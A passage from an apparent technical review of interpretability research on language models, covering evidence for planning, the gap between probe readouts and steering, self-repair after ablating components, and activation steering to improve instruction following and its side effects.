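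Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that the findings on Haiku come from a few examples in a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce them. The findings also don't hold for every model. Nainani and colleagues gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The latents for "habit" affected the output only at the final step, and they found no latent that both represented the rhyme in advance and shaped the words leading up to it.

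The same small model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort pairs by their second element, which requires writing the index 1 later in the line. Suppressing a latent for "1" several tokens before the index was due made the model close the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the program failed its test.

### Planned words and the words before them

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define a model as planning when an internal representation causes it both to produce a particular later word and to write a context that suits that word. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant".

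Success depended heavily on model size. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", the more common article. Performance on "an" improved at 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 80% at 14 billion. In a related task, the models had to say how many animals remained after some had left. The smaller models worked out that the answer was one but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they evidently didn't use the number to choose the verb.

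Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input, to find the representations of planned words. Setting the features for a word such as "accountant" to zero made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features had little effect. Changing the planned-word features hardly affected sentences that needed "a", probably because the models produce that article by default.

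The interventions became far weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, so much of the effect passed through those features. They also steered with the same planned-word features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The planned word often appeared, but "a" or "an" seldom came before it. This test counted only whether an article appeared, so it does not show that the models wrote the wrong one. In another test, the researchers supplied the wrong article themselves, and the best models still produced the planned word in 30% to 40% of cases, like completing "a" with "accountant". A planned word can therefore strongly influence the output even when it does not fit the text before it.

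Maar and colleagues found planning in 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation for one rhyme family from the average for another and added the result at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line. This changed the second line well before its last word. Gemma2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were among the weakest at rhyming.

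The same method worked on questions that a model could answer with phrases such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering at the question mark changed the answer and shifted the balance between "a" and "an" toward the article that fit the new answer. Unlike the children's stories, these questions already called for a noun with an article, which may be why the article shifted too.

The two studies reach different conclusions about couplets. Hanna and Ameisen could switch the rhyme about 40% of the time in their 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, while the larger model normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words written under steering made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did, so Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that the models prepare for a rhyme.

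The difference may come from how each team tested preparation. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the context and kept steering, and either could hide a weak contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word, stopped steering, and had the model complete the remaining text. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, which makes theirs the more sensitive test. Hanna and Ameisen did find some preparation when they steered with features for specific words. The largest model sometimes wrote "had a recurring dream" when steered towards "dream", although only about 10% of its outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted the preceding text.

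Maar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma2 9B, where two attention heads attend to the end of the first line while the model writes the second. They ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the activations they have under steering. In the four couplets examined, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the relevant logits. The heads therefore use the planned rhyme, at least in this model.

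Steering at the line break was somewhat less effective than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues suggest that later tokens still get the original rhyme directly from the unsteered last word. If so, this intact pathway partly offsets the intervention, much as a competing pathway would. The attention patterns fit this explanation, since Gemma3 27B, one of the models that responds to steering at the line break, attends to both positions while it writes the second line.

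### Readable information that gave no control

Hanna and Ameisen found a clear case in which a model's output could be predicted from its activations but rarely steered through them, unlike in the rhyming experiments. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe at the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced every layer's activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The intended animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change.

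Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, report a similar failure in an agent. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid of walls and open cells, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, reasoning in text before each move. The model's activations contained much of the information needed for the task. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe identified with 100% accuracy whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open, even in positions absent from the probe's training. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway.

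Okcu and colleagues try to measure such failures with a "belief–action gap", the value an agent loses by not taking the best move under its decoded beliefs. Across all decisions, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. The first figure is unreliable because the researchers had to infer what the agent valued from its choices. Their model of those values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

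They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Until then, the model was still choosing among several moves, so an effective intervention should have been able to make it favour one of them. The table shows how often different interventions made the model switch to the intended move.

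| Intervention | Switched to intended move |
|---|---|
| Added sentence endorsing the second choice, when the eventual move had a probability below 70% | 100% |
| Same sentence, when the eventual move had a probability of at least 95% | 62.5% |
| Activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens replaced in full | 20.8% |
| Steering direction for the intended move | 3.6% |
| Random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
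| A few dimensions of those activations replaced | 0% |

The targeted direction did no better than the random one, although a probe could read how settled the decision was from the same 12 tokens. The probe read how certain the agent was but not which move it preferred, so its readout gave no indication of how to turn the agent left instead of right.

Okcu and colleagues caution that the failed edits do not prove that the model ignores the information. Edits to the last 12 tokens leave all the earlier reasoning in the key-value cache, where the model can still read it when choosing a move. The animal experiment has the same problem because it changed only the last token of the prompt. Replacing the reasoning text changes the whole record of the reasoning, and had a much larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues paired one position in the grid with reasoning copied from another, the model gave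 the move from the copied reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made in that position only 13% to 17%.

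## What happens when part of a model is switched off

Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found that when part of a model is ablated, later components offset part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. This complicates ablation, which looks like the most direct test of the competition hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, removing a pathway that favours a rival response should bring the instructed response back, and removing the instruction's own pathway should let the rival take over, but only if the rest of the model carries on as before.

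### Backup heads in a small model

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts which of two names completes a sentence. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a shop and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary". They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56.

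Wang and colleagues identified three heads in the later layers that attend to "Mary" and raise its score, and called them name movers. The researchers knocked these heads out by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The averages keep the grammar but remove the information about which name to choose. Knocking out all three heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

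Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Four already behaved much like name movers before the knockout, but one of the others normally copied the wrong name. The team guessed that the backups came from dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them.

They also found two heads that lower the score of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them does. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the two negative heads suppress it less and "Mary"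 regains some of its score. This reduced suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair in the task.

The backup heads work differently. They normally attend less to the name because of the name movers' output, so removing that output makes them attend to the name and copy it more.

Self-repair can also hide the importance of a component that opposes the answer. McDougall and colleagues found that when they ablated one of the two negative heads, which suppress the answer, the other often suppressed it more. A pathway that opposes the answer could therefore be strong even if ablating part of it changes little.

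### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and ablated whole layers by replacing a layer's output with its output on other prompts.

One study compared the direct and total effects of each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with every later component held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later components can change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt whatever depends on the missing layer.

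In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The late MLPs lowered the preferred token's score in the intact model, which the paper calls erasure, but they lowered it less after an ablation. At the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

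DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break components and so favour networks that still work without them, but they call this conjecture.

They also use a toy model to show why an ablation alone can't identify the mechanism. Suppose an early component contributes x to the output. In the erasure case, a later component cancels whatever the early component contributes, so the output is zero whether or not the early component is present. In the backup case, the later component adds nothing while the early component is intact and supplies x when it is missing. Ablating the early component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though the later component was active before the ablation in the erasure case and inactive in the backup case.

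### Partial and unpredictable repair

Names and facts are narrow tasks, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in general text. They ablated single attention heads in models from several families, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Their measure compares how far the correct token's logit moved with how far it would have moved if nothing had compensated:

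self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated when the head was ablated, an effect called self-repair, but on average a small, noticeable loss remained. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case the prediction improved after the ablation.

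Part of this repair needs no reaction from any other head or MLP. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final vector by a factor S that is proportional to its length. An ablation usually shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the vector counts for more. If no later head or MLP changes its output,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

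In an invented example, the original logit is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, so rescaling alone produces 0.19 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair. In both places they treat the figure as a rough indication.

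Another part of self-repair comes from a few MLP neurons that work much like the negative heads in GPT-2. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x instead of x, and the 0.7x difference looks like repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation or follow simple rules.

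### Measuring an ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation does follow a simple rule. They attribute compensation to fixed connections between components, which also operate in the intact model. Because an ablation only compares the model before and after a component is switched off, they varied the strength of a component's signal in steps.

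The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Ahmad and colleagues paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, they kept the pairs it judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

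The team studied *directions*, which are smaller units than heads or layers. A direction is a fixed vector that a component adds to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation that depends on the prompt. A single MLP neuron is one example. The team searched the weights for directions that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity, then tested which of them supported the right verdict on both true and false statements. They call those directions the core. Llama's core is one neuron, which raises the scores of "true" and "yes" and lowers the score of "false". The cores of the other three models have two neurons each.

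The dose λ expresses any value v that a researcher gives to a core direction on a common scale. If the direction's activation is a on the prompt and a′ on the paired prompt, then

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of 1 keeps the direction at its natural value. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two prompts, favouring neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value for the opposite verdict.

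Standard ablations also fall on this scale, often in unexpected places. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2 for the true statement. This reverses the signal rather than silencing it, and makes it twice as strong as on the false statement. For the false statement, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the correct signal. In another pair, with activations of 4.5 and 3.5, zero is a dose of −8 for the true statement. Using the dataset's average instead of zero brings the dose close to 0 overall, but the dose can still be far from 0 for pairs whose activations differ little.

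Such variation might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. This would be hard to check, because a dose can be calculated only for a prompt with a matched partner, which ordinary text lacks.

### The nested intervention and the law

To measure what a later direction contributes, Ahmad and colleagues intervene twice in the same run. They hold the core at a chosen dose, then replace the later direction's activation with the one it has on the paired prompt, where they have dosed the core by the same rule. The contribution is the resulting loss of margin:

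E(λ) = margin with the core at dose λ − margin with the core at dose λ and the later direction replaced

A positive E means that the direction supports the right verdict, and a negative E that it opposes it. Dosing the core shifts both margins, so that shift cancels out. Across doses from 1 to −1, the results follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative γ a *counterweight* and one with a positive γ a *relay*. They fit a single γ for each direction but let *own* differ between true and false statements. The law fails for Mistral if *own* has to be the same for both.

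In an invented case with own = 0.5 and γ = −1, the contributions are as follows:

| Dose | State of the core | Contribution to the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | natural | −0.5 |
| 0 | neutral | 0.5 |
| −1 | reversed | 1.5 |

Intermediate doses distinguish the law from a backup that comes on only once the core's signal has gone. At a dose of 0.5, the law predicts a contribution of exactly 0, while the contribution from such a backup would still be −0.5. A researcher who compared only the intact model with a neutral core would see the direction go from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might conclude that the model had switched on a backup.

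### Results in four models

The table gives the combined margin on true and false statements before and after the researchers reversed the core.

| Model | Margin, core natural | Margin, core reversed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

By this measure, one or two neurons account for more than half of the effect. However, reversing the core pushes the model towards the wrong verdict, so it lowers the margin more than removing the core's support would. If the margin falls linearly with the dose, neutralising the core would lower it by only half as much, or 26% to 28%.

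Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. In Gemma, one counterweight's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core.

A reliable slope shows that a direction responds to the core, but the response may not be linear. To test whether it is, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range. The team acknowledges that the response could still curve gently, because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, but the results are evidence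 against a sudden switch.

The weights offer some further evidence of a connection that exists before anyone intervenes. The more closely a later direction's input weights matched the core's output vector, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the match did not predict whether the slope would be positive or negative, and it predicted how much a direction mattered in the intact model about as well as it predicted steepness.

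The team also returned to GPT-2's name task. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

### If the opposition was there all along

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, ablating a component ends opposition that other components were already exerting and doesn't activate backup components. A small effect is then poor evidence that the ablated component matters little, because the measured loss is its own contribution minus the amount the opposing components were cancelling. The result also shows that components can oppose a response while the model reliably gives it, as the competition hypothesis requires.

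But a negative slope doesn't prove that a direction opposed the answer beforehand. With own = 1 and γ = −1, the contributions at the three doses are 0, 1 and 2, so the direction would count as a counterweight even though it did nothing in the intact model. GPT-2's backup heads could fit the law in this way, held back by the name movers without working against them. The connection to the core existed all along, but only the component's contribution at a dose of 1 shows whether it also opposed the answer.

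A counterweight seems to restrain confident predictions, and it does not favour any particular rival response. It works against "true" when the statement is true and against "false" when it is false, and it can support the right verdict once the core is reversed. In Camassa and Shiller's test, by contrast, a competing pathway would favour "EU" whatever the instruction was.

The evidence comes from one true-false task and a single answer token, so it does not yet show how opposition changes as a conversation grows. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output concerns truth or falsity, and the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ considerably elsewhere in the models. The law holds only for doses between 1 and −1, beyond which the response levels off. It also describes a single pass through the network, but a steered model may recover over the course of an answer, and a fine-tuned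 model may recover over further training.

Self-repair may have sources other than rescaling. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures may be compatible, because deleting a head usually shortens the final vector, while swapping one natural activation for another doesn't necessarily do so.

### When the remaining pathway gives a different response

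Compensation in these experiments tends to preserve the original answer. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where an ablation changes the response instead, because the remaining pathway performs the task differently.

Feucht and colleagues studied how models repeat earlier text. Token-copying heads are ordinary induction heads, which copy one token at a time. Concept-copying heads attend to the end of the next word and seem to copy the word as a whole. To find concept-copying heads, they looked for heads whose output just before a word made the word's second token more likely. For example, Llama-2 splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", so the second token is "ax".

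They then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads of one kind with averages over random documents and tested the models on lists of words. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without concept-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copy English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | unaffected | accuracy drops |

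Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but removing the token-copying heads had a less clear-cut effect in Pythia-6.9B.

With 32 token-copying heads ablated, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied word for word. Llama-2-7B dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" from a sentence and rearranged the rest. Llama-3-8B, given a Python loop to copy, wrote an equivalent one-line version. These are individual examples. Ablating too many heads stopped the copying altogether.

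This is closer to competition than a counterweight is, because the two pathways can lead to different text. Before the ablation, the concept-copying heads were already attending to the end of the next word while the model repeated a phrase. Feucht and colleagues did not measure whether these heads were already raising the paraphrase's score. They may have supported the exact wording as long as the token-copying heads kept the model on it, and led to a paraphrase only after the token-copying heads were switched off.

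Camassa and Shiller propose that copying heads make models repeat "EU" against instructions. The two copying routes make this proposal harder to test. Disabling the token-copying heads might not restore "USA", because "EU" has a meaning and the concept-copying heads could copy it too. A researcher who ablated only one kind of head could wrongly conclude that copying was not the cause.

Language models seem to represent a translation task separately from the word being translated. When Feucht and colleagues copied the concept heads' activations from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, Llama-2-7B wrote the Chinese for "child". Copying activations from a different set of heads, called function vector heads, changed the output language but not the word's meaning. A model could therefore stop following an instruction about language and still produce the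 right content.

### Restoring a behaviour without explaining its failure

Researchers also run the test in reverse, using activation patching to try to restore a failed behaviour. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows that success can reveal little about the original failure. Its experiments used short blocks of input vectors, each trained to make an otherwise unchanged model carry out one operation, such as moving the first digit of a number to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. Nearly all the blocks worked well alone. With two blocks in the same prompt, no model averaged more than 7.6% accuracy, whereas every model averaged at least 88.2% when it applied them in separate calls.

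Transplanting activations from a working run raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases, and in 18 of those it also did better than a transplant from the wrong skill. According to the paper, this does not show that the failure occurred where the transplant went in, because a transplant shows what the intervention can do, not which pathway the natural failure followed. Other tests also found no shared cause. Replacing selected outputs with averages changed the result in none of 32 cases, and steering restored none.

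The same problem arises with drift. Restoring activations saved early in a conversation might make the model follow an instruction again much later, whether the instruction had faded or a competing one had outweighed it.

Switching off a suspected cause can also mislead. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to the second block, the effect of the first was still missing in all 22 cases. This doesn't rule out the second block as the original cause, because switching it off leaves an empty gap between the first block and the digits. In a separate test, an empty gap of 20 positions suppressed 63 of 66 skills that worked alone, so the gap itself might have suppressed the first block's effect.

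## Steering a model towards an instruction: gains and side effects

Researchers can also try to strengthen the instruction itself instead of removing a rival response. Steering can do this even when the prompt doesn't contain the instruction. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built vectors for three kinds of instruction: output format (such as JSON or capital letters), length, and words that an answer must include or avoid. They tested four small models: Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

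### From a written instruction to a vector

Each vector comes from pairs of prompts. One prompt is a plain request, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and the other adds an instruction to answer in JSON. Stolfo and colleagues computed the usual difference of averages from the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. They then divided it by its own length to get a unit vector u, which keeps only the direction. For format instructions, the steering strength c depends on the model's current activation:

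c = z − (h · u)

h′ = h + cu

Here h · u is how far the activation already extends along u, and z is the average of h · u over prompts that contain the instruction. If z is 10 and h · u is 4, c is 6. If h · u is 10, the intervention adds nothing, and if it is 12, the intervention subtracts 2.

Stolfo and colleagues added the vector at every token position, citing Li and colleagues' finding that models drift from instructions as they write. Recalculating the strength c at each token would automatically make up for any fading along u, but the paper is unclear about whether they did this. In the method section, they calculate c from the activation at a given position, while in the limitations section they describe the strength as fixed throughout the reply.

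### Gains with and without the written instruction

The format tests used 163 prompts from IFEval. With the instruction deleted from the prompt, the models still satisfied it about 10% of the time by accident, for example by writing a reply without commas. Steering raised this to about 30%, a significant gain in all four models. With the written instruction in place, accuracy was already between 60% and 90%. The paper reports a noticeable further gain from steering in two models, but only Phi-3's met its threshold for significance.

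Writing the instruction down therefore worked much better than using the vector alone. Part of the gap comes from instructions that the vectors could not capture. Stolfo and colleagues chose a layer for each instruction on separate prompts and didn't steer if no layer helped. No layer helped in any model for the instruction to answer with one of three fixed phrases. Another required the reply to end with a particular sentence that differed from prompt to prompt, and an average over many such sentences can't specify any one of them.

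Length was easier to control, since a single vector for "be brief" works at many strengths. On one request for a film plot, Phi-3 wrote 324 words without steering, 203 at strength 10, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. Stolfo and colleagues also told the model to use at most one, two, three, four or five sentences, and steering at strength 20 significantly improved compliance with every limit. This test doesn't show that the vector made the model better at counting sentences, because any push towards brevity helps a model stay under a maximum.

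In the word tests, the vector for "do not use this word" unexpectedly made the forbidden word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues built a vector for including the word and subtracted it. One model, told not to use "step", wrote "By following these steps" without steering and "By following this comprehensive guide" with it.

A ban has to name the word it forbids, so the instruction may also push the model towards using it. However, the result shows only what happens when researchers add the vector, and a model given the ban in its prompt may have other components that suppress the word. Subtracting the vector significantly reduced banned words in both models tested when the prompt contained no ban, but only in Gemma when the prompt contained one. The gains for required words were not significant in either setting.

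To check whether steering made replies worse, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about the quality of each reply. Steering without the written instruction lowered the quality score slightly more than steering with it did, and about as much as adding the written instruction did. A few replies became repetitive or nonsensical.

These experiments used single replies, so they can't show whether steering prevents drift. The gain from steering when the instruction is already present fits both the fading and the competition hypotheses, as does the gain from repeating an agent's plan.

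### Limiting the push at each token

A strong push towards an instruction can damage the rest of the answer, a problem known as oversteering. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, propose a method called Directer that adjusts the push at every token. It adds no vector. Instead, it multiplies the cached keys of the instruction's tokens by a factor α, set to 100. An attention score is proportional to the key, so

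new score = α × old score

Scaling the keys by 100 turns a score of 0.05 into 5, which raises the token's weight before normalisation from about 1.05 to 148. A score of −0.05 becomes −5, which reduces the weight to almost zero. Scaling the keys therefore amplifies a head's existing tendency to attend to a token or ignore it, whereas Li and colleagues' split-softmax always gives the prompt a larger share of attention. This may explain why Kang and Kim's results hardly changed for values of α between 10 and 100,000, since the tendency is already close to all-or-nothing well before α reaches 100,000.

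Directer runs the model both with and without the scaling. It accepts the steered model's favourite token only if

its probability without steering ≥ β × the highest probability without steering

with β set to 0.5. Suppose that the unsteered model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 and an opening brace 0.3. Steering may choose the brace, because 0.3 is more than half of 0.5. If the brace had only 0.2, Directer would reject it, halve the number of steered layers and try again, keeping the layers where scaling has the largest effect on the network. When no layers are left, it uses the ordinary output.

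Under this rule, Directer can protect an instruction only if no competing pathway clearly outweighs it. If contrary examples have pushed the instructed answer down to 0.27 and the rival up to 0.73, the instructed answer falls short of the required 0.365 and the rival stays in place.

Kang and Kim measured oversteering with school mathematics problems that also required a particular answer format. They compared Directer with two other ways of directing attention to an instruction. PASTA suppresses attention to everything else in selected heads, and SpotLight keeps a set share of attention on the instruction. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

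| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA, published settings | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, tuned | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, published settings | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, tuned | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Directer | 99.1% | 86.9% |

PASTA with its published settings ranked first on format but got more than half of the problems wrong. The tuned versions did better, but Kang and Kim tuned them on IFEval, so other settings might have suited the mathematics problems more.

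Worked examples matched Directer here without any intervention inside the model, but they were less useful elsewhere. On IFEval, the model satisfied every instruction in 73.5% of prompts without intervention, 74.8% with examples and 78.8% with Directer. The examples also lowered scores on two of three tests with long inputs.

Some of Directer's gain does not depend on finding the instruction. Averaged over IFEval's two scores, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.8% with the full method. When Kang and Kim scaled randomly chosen prompt tokens instead, accuracy rose to 79.2%, about two-fifths of the full improvement, though this score varied by about a point between runs.

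### Separating the wrong amount from the wrong change

An intervention can change the target by the wrong amount or change something else. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure these two errors separately. They asked models to rewrite texts and scored the results for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They steered the models with prompts and further training rather than changes to activations, but the same measures work for any intervention with numerical targets.

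Each text is a point with one coordinate per property. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the requested result and ẑ the actual one. The error is the vector z* − ẑ, which splits into a part parallel to the requested change and a part at right angles to it:

steering error = length of (z* − ẑ)

miscalibration = length of the parallel part / length of (z* − z₀)

orthogonality = length of the right-angled part / length of (ẑ − z₀)

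Miscalibration measures the error relative to the change the user requested, while orthogonality, which captures side effects, measures it relative to the change the model made.

Suppose that a user requests a change of (4, 0), which raises reading difficulty by four units and leaves formality alone. The model produces a change of (3, 2). (The paper scales every property from 0 to 1, but whole numbers are easier to follow.) The remaining error is (1, −2), so

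steering error = √(1² + 2²) = 2.24

miscalibration = 1 / 4 = 0.25

orthogonality = 2 / √(3² + 2²) = 0.55

The model fell a quarter short of the requested difficulty and made the text more formal, which nobody had asked for. Adjusting the strength can correct only the first problem. If strength simply scales the whole change up or down, the figures are as follows:

| Relative strength | Actual change | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
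|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | 2.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 1 | (3, 2) | 2.24 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 1.33 | (4, 2.67) | 2.67 | 0 | 0.55 |

A researcher who measured only reading difficulty would choose the last row, where the difficulty is exactly right but the total error is larger than before.

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, larger models were better calibrated but still had severe side effects. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Median orthogonality, which measures side effects, was 0.718 even for Llama 3.3 70B, the best in its family. When Llama 3.3 made a text harder to read, it also tended to make it more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move these two properties in the same direction and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. Side effects remained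 even when a model was told to change nothing else.

Reinforcement learning on a simpler version of the task reduced the smaller model's average steering error from 0.300 to 0.119. Almost all of the improvement came from calibration, while orthogonality worsened slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The starting value was low partly because the untrained model returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. A low orthogonality score therefore means little unless the targeted attribute has also changed.

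### Good scores with poor fidelity

Raedler and colleagues steered models against social stereotypes. In pretrained models, stereotypical outputs became rarer, as intended, but in fine-tuned models, steering mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. This failure, which an overall score did not show, led them to introduce the term intervention fidelity.

A combined score can hide whether a model has become less stereotyped or only produces fewer unrelated outputs. Suppose 40% of a model's outputs are stereotypical, 20% are unrelated to the prompt, and the score is the remaining 40%. The score rises to 55% if stereotypical outputs fall to 25%, but it also rises to 55% if unrelated outputs fall to 5% and the model stays as stereotyped as before.

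Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning that they concentrate along a few directions. A vector for one behaviour would then overlap with directions for others. Pushing an activation 10 units along one direction moves it one unit along another if the cosine between them is 0.1, and six units if the cosine is 0.6. One could test the hypothesis by measuring whether the overlap grows during fine-tuning and whether it predicts which outputs steering suppresses.

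Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe a score that rose as the model stopped doing part of its task. They studied a method meant to improve mathematical reasoning in many languages. It rests on the idea that language-specific variation in the middle layers interferes with reasoning. Researchers run a model on the same problems in several languages, find the directions in which its activations differ, and edit the part of the activation that lies along them:

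h′ = h − λ × (part of h along the language directions)

The standard version of the method uses a positive λ in the middle layers, which weakens the language signal, and a negative λ near the output, which strengthens it again. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 settings on Qwen2.5-7B, with 250 problems in each of 11 languages. They counted an answer as a full success only if it was correct and in the language of the problem.

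| Setting | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Highest accuracy (ten directions) | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Most full successes (one direction) | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The most accurate setting solved 81 more of the 2,750 problems, but 328 of its correct answers were in the wrong language, up from five. The best setting by the stricter measure gained 44 full successes. Punglia and colleagues chose that setting on the same problems they used to evaluate it, and say it needs to be confirmed on new ones.

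They also showed that a change of language alone can raise accuracy by a similar amount. Without changing the activations or translating the problem, they replaced the worked examples and the cue for the answer with English or Chinese versions. The English versions raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.78 points but lowered the share of answers in the right language by 64.71 points. The Chinese versions raised accuracy by 3.42 points and lowered that share by 95.45 points.

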